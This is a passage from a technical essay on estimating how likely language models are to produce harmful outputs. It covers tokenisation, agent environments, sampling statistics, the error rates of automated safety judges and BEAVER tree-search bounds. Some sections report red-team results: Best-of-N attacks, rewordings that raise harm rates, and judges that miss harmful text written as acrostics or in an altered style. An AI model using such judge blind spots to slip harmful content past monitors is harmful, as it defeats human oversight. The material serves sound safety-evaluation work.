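Judges and readers see text, but the measure is defined on token sequences, and several token sequences can produce the same text. If $\kappa$ is the function that joins tokens into text, the probability that the output is the text $s$ is

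$$P(\text{text}=s)=\sum_{x:\ \kappa(x)=s}p(x).$$

Suppose a model's vocabulary is a, b, ab and EOS, and at every step it draws these tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. It can produce the text "ab" as the token ab followed by EOS, with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or as a, b and then EOS, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.008. The probability of the text is the sum, 0.128.

A tokeniser, the program that converts text into tokens, normally returns just one of the possible sequences, called the canonical tokenisation. Here we take it to be the one that uses the token ab wherever possible. It accounts for 94% of the probability of "ab". A text of $n$ copies of "ab" has $2^n$ token sequences, and the canonical one accounts for $(0.3/0.32)^n$ of the text's probability, which is 52% for ten copies and 0.16% for a hundred. Real models learn mainly from canonical sequences and give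 them a far larger share of the probability, but that share can still shrink in the same way as the text gets longer.

*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) argues that researchers should score a text by the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenisations. The paper estimated this sum from 128 tokenisations of each document. The gain was largest on abstracts of scientific papers, which were unlike the news articles in the training data. Their perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per word, was up to 1.9% lower. This difference compounds over a text, so at the same rate a 200-word abstract would be about 40 times as probable as its canonical tokenisation suggests.

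Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that computing the sum exactly is, in general, #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The abstract of their paper can be tokenised in more than 10^267 ways with the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. For short answers to quiz questions, however, they never found an estimated sum meaningfully higher than the canonical probability.

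The canonical tokenisation can, however, receive very little of a string's probability. For the string "Hypnopaturist", one model gave 0.9948 of the probability to the tokens "Hyp", "no", "patu" and "rist", and only 0.0004 to the canonical "Hyp", "nop", "atu" and "rist". Scoring only the canonical version would underestimate this string's probability by a factor of about 2,500. Geh and colleagues also found that the share of generated texts with a canonical tokenisation fell as the texts grew longer, mostly because of program code and languages other than English. The canonical probability is therefore a reasonable approximation for a short English sentence, but it is doubtful for long outputs, code or invented words.

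Tokenisation also matters at the boundary between prompt and output. In the toy model, the first token is a with probability 0.2 and ab with probability 0.3, so outputs begin with the letter a with probability 0.5. They begin with "ab" with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32. Given that the text begins with a, the next letter is therefore b with probability 0.32/0.5 = 0.64. But if we put "a" in the prompt, the tokeniser turns it into the token a, and the probability that b comes next is only 0.1, because the text can no longer start with the token ab.

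*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in GPT-2. After the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the token " one", which begins with a space, has probability 0.98. If the prompt ends with a space, the probability of "one" falls to 5 × 10^-7. The paper's remedy is to condition on the prompt's characters by summing the probabilities of the token sequences in its covering. The covering contains every token sequence that produces the prompt's text and reaches the end of it only with the last token, which may run past the end. For the string "Hello, worl" in GPT-2, the covering has 36,608 members, but the one that ends in the token for "world" accounts for 98% of the total probability. A search that keeps only the most probable members is therefore usually accurate. In tests on four open models, including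 Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's phi-4, the error changed little once the search kept eight or more groups of candidates.

Vieira and colleagues regard conditioning on the tokeniser's version of the prompt as a mistake. For a safety measurement, whether it is a mistake depends on what the deployed software does. If the software feeds in the canonical tokens, the system's true probability in the GPT-2 example is 5 × 10^-7, even though that is an odd prediction about English. The prompt's tokens are then fixed, so the measurement only has to sum probabilities over the output's tokenisations.

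Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, computed part of this sum for Llama 2 and Google's open Gemma 3 models. All terms are positive, so the sum over any set of distinct tokenisations is a guaranteed lower bound on the total. They included the tokenisations that split one canonical token in two, which hold much of the non-canonical probability, and added others at random. Importance sampling, which draws tokenisations from a changed model and reweights them, gave a value lower than this partial sum in 52% to 83% of cases with the same number of samples, so those estimates were provably too low. Importance sampling can still be unbiased, because an estimator that is usually somewhat low and occasionally much too high can be correct on average.

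Direct sampling avoids the problem because we draw tokens, join them into text and show the text to the judge, so every tokenisation occurs with the probability the model gives it. Errors arise when we score a fixed text or define an event by a list of tokens. If we block the token ab in the toy model and rescale, the text "ab" still appears with probability 2/7 × 1/7 × 4/7, or about 0.023.

The tokeniser's options are also part of the specification, because they can change the probabilities. Carrasco and colleagues measured which professions GPT-2 associated with men and women. One option determined whether "medicine" was encoded as a single token with a leading space or as the three tokens "med", "ic" and "ine", and the probabilities differed considerably between the two versions.

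### Conversations and agents

So far we have assumed that the model writes everything after the prompt. But an agent issues a command, receives the result from its environment, and continues from there. In a conversation, the user's replies play the same role as those results. The model's distributions don't give the probability of a particular result or reply, so they don't determine the probability of a transcript.

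Let $x_i$ be the model's $i$-th message, $y_i$ the reply and $h_{i-1}$ the transcript before that turn. We need a second family of conditional probabilities, $r$, for the environment:

$$P(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid h_{i-1})\,r(y_i\mid h_{i-1},x_i).$$

If all replies consist of tokens, the earlier construction still works, with the environment supplying the next-token distributions on its turns. But an environment may have a state that no finite vocabulary describes, such as the exact time or a physical measurement. The earlier proof of countable additivity relied on a finite vocabulary, so we need a different proof for this case.

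Suppose we have a distribution for the first item and, for every $n$, a rule that gives the distribution of the next item from the first $n$. If these distributions depend measurably on the history, then by the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences agrees with all of them. The items can come from any measurable spaces.

Suppose the cylinder sets $C_1\supseteq C_2\supseteq\dots$ have probabilities that stay above some positive number. The proof constructs a sequence that lies in all of them, one item at a time. The probability of $C_n$ is the average, over the first item, of its conditional probability given that item. If these conditional probabilities tended to 0 for every first item, their average would too. So for some first item they stay above a positive number. We fix that item and choose the second in the same way, then the third, and so on. Once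 we have fixed all the items on which $C_n$ depends, its conditional probability is either 0 or 1, and it is positive, so it is 1. The sequence therefore lies in every $C_n$. Hence if shrinking cylinder sets have no sequence in common, their probabilities tend to 0, which is what countable additivity requires.

The theorem holds for any $r$ and doesn't determine which one to use. Suppose an agent runs a destructive command with probability 0.001 when a file search succeeds and 0.05 when it fails. If 1% of searches fail in a test environment, the overall probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0015. If 20% fail in real use, it is 0.0108, about seven times as high, though the model and its settings are the same. Simulated users, recorded web pages and freshly installed computers each have their own $r$, and live websites change from day to day.

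An attacker who picks each reply deliberately doesn't follow a fixed distribution. One can instead use the highest probability that any attacker strategy could achieve, which is a different quantity from an average over ordinary users. The event may also concern the environment's state, such as whether a database still exists, and a transcript can be wrong about that.

Direct sampling can be done by running the environment without knowing $r$. So can importance sampling if only the model changes, because each factor $r$ cancels between the numerator and denominator of the weight. A tree search that adds up exact probabilities, however, needs the values of $r$.

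### Numerical differences and missing probabilities

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Programs often keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

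Serving software processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups its additions. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. Under greedy decoding, which should be deterministic, a tiny difference can swap two nearly tied tokens, after which the rest of the output can diverge. The outputs are then random, and their distribution depends on other users' traffic. Under truncation, a token at the edge of the permitted set can switch between zero and positive probability.

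The probabilities computed while generating a text token by token can also differ from those computed by scoring the finished text in a single run. The two would agree under exact arithmetic, but separate programs may use different number formats or add numbers in a different order. A much larger discrepancy than rounding arises if one program reports probabilities before temperature and truncation are applied and the other reports them afterwards.

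Errors in token probabilities affect direct sampling on the live system least, because it draws from the system's actual distribution, although that distribution may shift with the load. Methods that multiply many token probabilities, as importance weighting does, are more sensitive. Suppose the logarithm of each token's probability is off by about 0.01. Over 1,000 tokens, independent errors mostly cancel and leave a total of about 0.3, which changes the product by a factor of about 1.4. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is about 10 and the factor is about 22,000. A bound from a tree search is guaranteed only for the probabilities used in the search, so it applies to the served model only if one also bounds the difference between those probabilities and the served model's.

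Many commercial interfaces return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. Pohl and colleagues restricted their tests to open models because their comparison needed direct access to the scores. With text alone, an outside evaluator can sample outputs and count how many have the property, but can't compute importance weights or add up probabilities in a tree.

### What a reported probability must state

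| Choice | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version of the weights and the number format |
| Prompt | The full token sequence, including the system prompt, special tokens and tool descriptions |
| Decoding | Temperature, $k$, nucleus threshold, blocked tokens and the order in which they apply |
| Length | The cap on tokens or turns, and how cut-off outputs count |
| Event | The judge, whether it reads text or tokens, and whether it reads partial or finished outputs |
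| Tokenisation | The tokeniser's options and, for scored texts, which token sequences the sum includes |
| Environment | The tools, starting state and source of user replies, with dates for anything live |
| Software | The programs that generated and scored the outputs, the hardware and the batch settings |

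## Direct sampling, confidence intervals and errors by the judge

With the model, its settings and the judge fixed, the simplest way to measure the probability is direct sampling, also called plain Monte Carlo. We draw $n$ outputs independently, apply the judge to each, and divide the number judged to have the property by $n$.

### The sample size

Assume at first that the judge makes no mistakes. Each verdict is then 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent verdicts add up, which gives their average a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

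$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}\quad\text{for small } p.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of hits, the precision depends on how many hits we collect, and a hundred of them give a relative error of about 10%. For a relative error of $\delta$ we need

$$n=\frac{1-p}{\delta^2 p}.$$

In the first toy model, where the output contains b with probability 0.163, a thousand outputs give a standard error of 0.012, or 7% of the true value. For a probability of one in a million, a standard error of 10% of the true value requires about 10^8 outputs. At 500 tokens per output and 100 tokens per second, generating that many outputs for a single prompt takes 16 years, or six days on a thousand parallel streams.

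Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs for each of 313 requests. By this formula, a sample of that size gives a relative error of 10% or less only where the probability is at least about 1%. At a probability of one in 10,000, the expected number of hits is one and the relative error is 100%.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The textbook 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are few hits. With one hit in 10,000 outputs its lower end is negative, and with none it shrinks to the single point zero. Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, uses the exact binomial distribution instead. For $x$ hits, its ends $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

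$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2},$$

with $\alpha=0.05$ for 95% confidence. Below $p_L$, a count of $x$ or more would be too surprising, and above $p_U$, a count of $x$ or fewer would be. Whatever the true probability, the interval contains it in at least 95% of repetitions.

If 10 of 10,000 sampled outputs have the property, the estimated probability is 10^-3 and the confidence interval runs from 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-3, so even the leading digit is uncertain. Angell and colleagues use this case to show how unreliable their estimates are for the rarest harms, although the upper end is misprinted in their paper as 1.8 × 10^-4, which is below the estimate.

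### No hits

If none of the $n$ outputs is a hit, the lower end is 0. For the upper end, we look for the probability at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 10,000 sampled outputs has the property, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3 in 10,000, because $-\ln 0.05=2.996$. Nazeri and colleagues still use $\alpha/2$ in this case, which raises the bound to 3.7 in 10,000. Both bounds are valid, but the one-sided version puts the whole 5% error probability on the upper end.

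A clean sample of $n$ outputs is evidence against probabilities well above $3/n$, but hardly any evidence that the probability is zero. For example, 10,000 clean outputs barely distinguish a model that can never produce the event from one that produces it with probability one in 100,000, because the second model would also give 10,000 clean outputs about 90% of the time.

If no sampled output has the property, the lower confidence bound stays at zero however many outputs are sampled, because a true probability of zero would always produce this result. One output with the property among 10,000 raises the bound to 2.5 × 10^-6. Without such an output, a positive lower bound has to come from another method, such as the tree search that Nazeri and colleagues compare with sampling.

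| True probability | Outputs for a 10% relative error | Clean outputs for a 95% upper bound at this value |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | about 10,000 | about 300 |
| 10^-3 | about 100,000 | about 3,000 |
| 10^-4 | about 1 million | about 30,000 |
| 10^-6 | about 100 million | about 3 million |

### Stopping early and reusing prompts

The interval assumes that we chose $n$ in advance. If we instead stop at the first hit, at draw $N$, the estimate $1/N$ is too high on average, because an early hit gives a very large estimate. Its mean is $p\ln(1/p)/(1-p)$, which is about seven times the true value when $p$ is one in a thousand. The interval is less affected. If we calculate it as though $N$ had been fixed, the lower end is exactly right and the upper end is higher than necessary. For a first hit at draw 10,000, the upper end is 5.6 in 10,000, although 3.7 in 10,000 would be high enough.

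Restarting after a hit makes the confidence bound unreliable. If the true probability is 3 in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 outputs has a 5% chance of containing no hits. A tester who discards every batch with a hit and reports the first clean one has a 40% chance of finding one within ten batches. A valid bound requires either counting all the batches or dividing the 5% error probability among the allowed attempts. With ten attempts allowed, the upper bound from a clean batch rises from 3 to 5.3 in 10,000.

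The same adjustment applies when bounding many prompts at once. Angell and colleagues found no flagged output for about 82% of the requests they gave to Olmo-3-7B. Considered alone, each of these requests has an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. For all 313 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the bound for each of these requests has to rise to 8.7 in 10,000.

Reusing a prompt is correct if the question is about that prompt. If it is about the average over many prompts, repeated outputs from the same prompt carry less information than new prompts would. With $k$ randomly chosen prompts, $m$ outputs each and $p_i$ the probability for prompt $i$, the variance of the estimated average is

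$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{k}+\frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{km}.$$

Sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only the second term. Suppose 1% of prompts lead to harm with probability 0.1 and the rest never do, so the average is 0.001. A test of 100 prompts with 100 outputs each includes none of the dangerous prompts with probability 0.37. The upper bound calculated from the 10,000 harmless outputs is then 3 in 10,000, less than a third of the true average. With 10,000 different prompts and one output each, the probability of seeing no harmful output is about 0.00005.

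Differences between prompts can be far larger than this. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. With Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated a probability of harm of 1.3 × 10^-7 for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 0.28 for its most harmful rewording.

### The judge as a measuring instrument

If we define the event as "this judge flags the output", the judge can't be wrong. Usually, though, an automatic judge stands in for a careful human reading, and then it makes two kinds of error. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the probability that it flags a harmful output, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a harmless one. The false-negative rate is $1-s$. Direct sampling then estimates the flag rate

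$$q=sp+f(1-p).$$

Take a true probability of $10^{-5}$, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of $10^{-3}$. In ten million outputs we would expect these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The judge flags about 0.1% of the outputs, and only 0.9% of those flags are correct. The confidence interval for the flag rate, 0.00099 to 0.00103, is narrow but a hundred times too high as an estimate of how often outputs have the property. Drawing more outputs narrows the interval without correcting this error. The flag rate can't fall below about 0.001 however safe the model becomes, because the judge would still flag about that share of outputs by mistake.

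An upper bound remains valid even if the judge produces false positives. Since $sp\le q$, the true probability $p$ is at most $q/s$. A tester with no flags in 10,000 outputs can therefore still report an upper bound of 3.3 in 10,000, provided that the sensitivity $s$ really is 0.9.

### How often judges are wrong

Published error rates for safety judges are mostly far higher than one in a thousand. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take speech as input, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged as unsafe 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe, or 14%, and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones, or 1.6%. All 43 false positives began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly.

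In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts labelled 270 responses, and the judge more often missed violations (26 cases) than flagged safe responses. The paper gives a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, but these appear to be shares of all 270 responses. If so, the reported precision of 94.4% implies that the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

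*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest human audit covered here, attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests, ran the StrongREJECT judge on the outputs, and had people label 6,642 of those it flagged. People rated 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs). On a balanced subset, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

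That last test contained only outputs that one judge had already flagged, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. It shows that judges do badly on hard cases, and other judges' error rates on ordinary outputs may be much lower. The 22% matters more for rare events, because a search for rare harm consists largely of checking flagged outputs. Angell and colleagues used the same StrongREJECT judge at nearly the same threshold. Their requests contained no attacks, so the 22% doesn't apply directly, but it is a further reason to doubt that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

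Evaluations often count an attack on a request as successful once a judge flags any output, so repeated attempts make a false flag likely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before a correction for false flags and the lowest after it.

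Combining judges may not solve the problem, because their errors can be correlated. The audit found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. If the errors were independent, combining judges would work, since two judges with false-positive rates of $10^{-3}$ would both flag only one in a million harmless outputs.

Error rates also vary with the material being judged. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, raised a safety judge's false-negative rate by up to 0.24 by changing only the style of the outputs. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, ran seven judges on 37,660 Chinese responses from four models. On the adversarial queries, no judge had both the highest sensitivity and the lowest false-positive rate, and all seven missed more harmful text when it was written as an acrostic. Other models supplied most of the reference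 labels and three experts audited samples, so errors that all the models share may not show up. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on openly violent content.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know $s$ and $f$, we can solve the equation for the flag rate:

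$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example it gives (0.00100899 − 0.001)/0.899 = 10^-5, as it should. In practice people label a calibration set, which yields estimates of $s$ and $f$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the approximate variance of the corrected estimate. With $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful outputs in the calibration set, it is

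$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+p^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

The correction works well for common properties. In a simulation with error rates of 10% and 30%, 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while uncorrected intervals almost never did.

For rare events, the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Suppose people label 10,000 harmless outputs to measure $f$. They should find about ten false positives. If they find nine, the corrected probability is 1.2 × 10^-4, which is twelve times too high, and if they find eleven, it is negative. Reducing the error from this source to 10% of $p$ would take about 1.2 billion labelled outputs. If people labelled the model's outputs without using the judge, ten million would be enough for the same precision.

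Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge works better than direct labelling for the same human effort. If the judge is right 99.9% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs, it does so only if the true probability is above about 0.001. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) similarly find that testing whether a failure rate is below a limit requires a better judge when failures are rarer. They also warn that their normal approximations may be less accurate for rare failures.

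Another correction, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled rate in the calibration set and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's flag rates on the test and calibration sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers it alongside Rogan and Gladen's method, which divides by $s-f$ and so becomes unstable when $s-f$ is small. PPI++ avoids that division but barely helps here, because even with unlimited judged outputs, the fraction by which it can reduce the variance of the human estimate is at most the squared correlation between verdict and truth, which is 0.8% in the example.

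All such corrections also assume that the calibration results apply to the test outputs. For Rogan and Gladen's method, the judge must have the same $s$ and $f$ on the calibration and test outputs. The proportion of harmful outputs may differ between the two sets, but a change in style like the one Eiras and colleagues tested can violate the assumption.

### Reading the flagged outputs

It is a better use of human effort to have people read only the outputs the judge flags. In the example, they would read about 10,090 of the ten million outputs and confirm 90. The confirmed rate is 9 × 10^-6, with a relative error of about 11%, and it includes no false positives if the readers make no mistakes. It estimates $sp$, which is at most $p$, so the lower end of its confidence interval is also a valid lower confidence bound on $p$.

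However, the readers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 10,000 false flags, they would add 100 false cases to the 90 real ones. A second, independent reading of every confirmed case would remove most of the false ones.

The ten missed cases remain uncounted, and they are hard to find among almost ten million unflagged outputs. Someone who read 10,000 of those outputs at random would probably find none, which would only bound the rate of missed harm at 3 in 10,000, thirty times the probability we want to measure. Testing the judge on a collection of known harmful outputs gives an estimate of $s$, but the outputs a model produces on its own may be harder for the judge to recognise.

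*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case outside safety. The automatic check on a company's food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, but people who read all of them confirmed 23 defects. The judge often noted such problems. The check missed them mainly because it ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only for crashes or violations of a few fixed rules. Reviewing only the flagged conversations would have found nothing, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, the Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover the defect rate from a flag rate of zero.

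### When direct sampling is enough

Direct sampling is enough for an estimate if we can sample about $100/p$ outputs, and for an upper bound if we can sample about three divided by the bound. The judge's false-positive rate must also be well below $p$, or people must be able to read every flagged output. A test of 100,000 outputs can measure a probability of one in a thousand quite well. If no output is flagged and the judge rarely misses harm, it can also show that a probability is below about 3 in 100,000. Direct sampling may be the only method available for an agent on live websites or a model behind an interface that returns only text.

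To estimate a much smaller probability, or to get a positive lower bound when sampling finds no hits, we need a method that searches for harmful outputs and records their probabilities. Such a method doesn't correct the judge's errors, so with the judge in the example, an exact sum over all flagged outputs, or an estimate from correctly weighted samples, would still give 0.00101 instead of 0.00001. But people can check the outputs it finds, and the total probability of the distinct outputs they confirm is a lower bound.

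## Bounds from searching the tree of continuations

If we can read a model's next-token probabilities, we can search for outputs that have the property and add up their probabilities to get a guaranteed lower bound.

We can picture the possible outputs as paths through a tree. The root is the empty prefix, every other node is a longer prefix, and each node has one branch for every token in the vocabulary. As before, $\bar p(s)$ is the probability that the output begins with the prefix $s$. We expand a node by running the model once on its prefix, which gives the probability of each branch leaving it.

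Suppose that the event is a violation that later text can't undo. At any point in the search, each prefix at the edge of the explored tree has violated the rule, has ended without a violation, or is still open. Let $L$ be the total probability of the violating prefixes and $R$ that of the open ones, which is the unexplored mass. An open prefix $s$ leads to a violation with its continuation probability $g(s)$, which we don't know but which lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

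$$P(E)=L+\sum_{s\text{ open}}\bar p(s)\,g(s),\qquad L\le P(E)\le L+R.$$

Expanding a prefix replaces it with longer prefixes whose probabilities add up to its own, so the lower bound $L$ never falls and the upper bound $L+R$ never rises.

### Three expansions by hand

Take a model with the tokens a, b, c and EOS, where b is forbidden. These are some of its next-token distributions:

| Prefix | a | b | c | EOS |
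|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| a a | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

We always expand the open prefix with the highest probability:

| Expanded prefix | Violating, $L$ | Ended without b | Open, $R$ | Bounds on $P(E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.02 to 0.87 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.05 to 0.66 |
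| a a | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.51 |

Before the last expansion, the open prefixes were "a a" with probability 0.30, "c" with 0.25 and "a c" with 0.06. If we had expanded "c" instead of "a a", we would have found a violation with probability 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, and the bounds would have been 0.15 and 0.635. This lower bound is almost twice as high as the one we got, but the gap is wider. The best order of expansion therefore depends on whether we want a narrow range or evidence of harm.

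### Models that allow an exact answer

If the model is a finite Markov chain, we can merge prefixes that have the same future instead of searching the tree. Suppose that at the start and after a, the model draws a, b and EOS with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. After b, it draws them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The event is that the output contains at least two b's.

A finite-state machine, or automaton, can track this property by counting b's up to two. All we need to know about a prefix is the last token and the count. Let $x$ be the probability of success when no b has appeared, $y$ the probability just after the first b, and $z$ the probability when the last token is a and one b has appeared. Then

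$$x=0.5x+0.1y,\qquad y=0.2z+0.3,\qquad z=0.5z+0.1.$$

The last equation gives $z=0.2$, so $y=0.34$ and $x=0.068$. The model can write outputs of any length, but three equations settle the probability exactly.

In general there is one unknown for every pair of a model state and an automaton state. We set the unknown to 0 for every pair from which success is impossible, and the remaining linear equations then have exactly one solution.

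A transformer doesn't simplify in this way because each prefix needs its own state. Even with a length cap, the resulting Markov chain is the same as the tree. A limited context window doesn't help much either. Nazeri and colleagues define a model as a function of the last $C$ tokens, with the oldest token dropping out at each step, which makes it a finite Markov chain with up to $V^C$ states. For GPT-2, which reads at most 1,024 tokens, that is about 10^4,814. Merging prefixes that are only similar would make the chain smaller, but the result would no longer be exact, and we would need a separate proof to bound the error.

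### How BEAVER computes its bounds

Wadhwa and colleagues designed the BEAVER algorithm for models without such shortcuts. BEAVER bounds the probability that an output satisfies a safety property, so we subtract its bounds from 1 to get bounds on the probability of a violation.

The algorithm stores the explored prefixes that haven't violated the property in a trie, a tree-shaped data structure for strings with shared beginnings. The leaves of the trie form the frontier. Some of these leaves are complete outputs and the others are still open. At the start, the trie contains only the empty prefix and the bounds are 0 and 1. BEAVER then repeats three steps:

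1. Select the open prefix with the highest probability.
2. Run the model once on this prefix, check the property for each possible next token, and add the continuations that still satisfy it.
3. Recompute the bounds. The lower bound is the total probability of the complete leaves, and the upper bound also includes the open ones.

In the tree above, three rounds give bounds of 0.49 and 0.92 on the probability of an output without b. Subtracting them from 1 gives 0.08 and 0.51, as before.

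The bounds hold after every round, so we can stop at any time. The lower bound is valid because every complete leaf is an output that satisfies the property. The upper bound is valid because every satisfying output is either a complete leaf or a continuation of an open one, and the continuations of a prefix can't have a higher total probability than the prefix. BEAVER never discards a prefix of a satisfying output, because every such prefix must also satisfy the property.

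A prefix is never more likely than a shorter prefix it begins with, so if the search always expands the most likely open prefix, $n$ expansions cover the $n$ most likely non-violating prefixes in the whole tree. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried choosing prefixes at random in proportion to their probability, which gave somewhat wider bounds for all four models in that test. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average gap between the bounds was 0.032 instead of 0.019.

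Modern vocabularies have around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER doesn't store every continuation. In the main experiments it kept at most 500 tokens per expansion, stopped once the kept tokens had a total probability of 0.99, and stored at most 10,000 open prefixes. The first two limits are also used in top-k and nucleus sampling, but here they don't change the distribution, because BEAVER leaves the kept probabilities as they are. It adds everything it prunes to the upper bound, as if all of it led to satisfying outputs. The gap between the bounds can therefore never be smaller than the pruned mass, which averaged between 0.020 and 0.081 depending on the task. This is more than the gap of 0.01 at which a search was allowed to stop early.

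BEAVER handles properties of the form "always $\varphi$", where a program can check $\varphi$ on every prefix. It can also handle some properties that apply only to a finished text. To test whether a model writes a correct arithmetic expression, Wadhwa and colleagues accepted every prefix that could still become a valid expression and checked the answer when the closing bracket appeared.

### What BEAVER found

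Wadhwa and colleagues tested twelve open models on four tasks, with a budget of 100 model runs per prompt and a temperature of 1. The violations were a leaked email address (in outputs of up to 16 tokens), insecure code (up to 32), agreement with a stereotype (up to 48), and toxic text (up to 32). The prompts for the last three tasks also contained instructions that encouraged violations, so their results don't describe ordinary use.

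They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that the model violates the property with probability above 10%. The table gives the percentage of risky prompts for five of the models.

| Model | Leaked email | Insecure code | Stereotype | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.0 | 40.7 | 60.9 | 65.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 57.0 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
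| Mistral-Nemo | 66.0 | 10.3 | 82.2 | 2.2 |

The high numbers are strong evidence, because each risky prompt comes with a proof, provided that the checker is right about the violations. The low numbers are much weaker evidence. For Phi-4-14B, the searches on stereotypes and toxic text used an average of 99 of the 100 runs, so most ended with the bounds still far apart, and a zero means only that BEAVER did not prove any prompt risky. The paper makes this point about Llama-3.2-3B but describes Qwen3-4B as essentially safe on stereotypes and toxicity. Even where the gap fell below 0.01, a prompt not counted as risky could still lead to a violation up to 11% of the time.

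The comparison with sampling also needs care, because the sampling method tested differs from the direct sampling of the previous section. It adds up the probabilities of the distinct outputs it has drawn and ignores repeats, so it discards the information in the counts. On six of the models, BEAVER classified an average of 25.0% of the code prompts as risky, against 8.8% for this sampling method with ten times the budget. The averages were 6.6% against 2.0% for stereotypes and 10.3% against 4.0% for toxic text, while the two methods were about equal on email addresses.

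A budget of 1,000 tokens allows about 31 outputs of 32 tokens. If seven of them violate the property, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the probability of a violation is above 10%. Ordinary sampling would therefore have detected many of the same risky prompts, though with 95% confidence instead of certainty. The experiment doesn't support Wadhwa and colleagues' broad conclusion that sampling is the wrong basis for assessing risk whatever the budget.

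BEAVER identified more code prompts as risky at lower temperatures. For Qwen3-4B, the number rose from 68 of 204 at a temperature of 1 to 110 at 0.33. The paper's main results give 89 at a temperature of 1, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It attributes the rise at lower temperatures to the search resolving more probability per step. But lowering the temperature also changes how often the model violates the property, and the counts don't separate the two effects.

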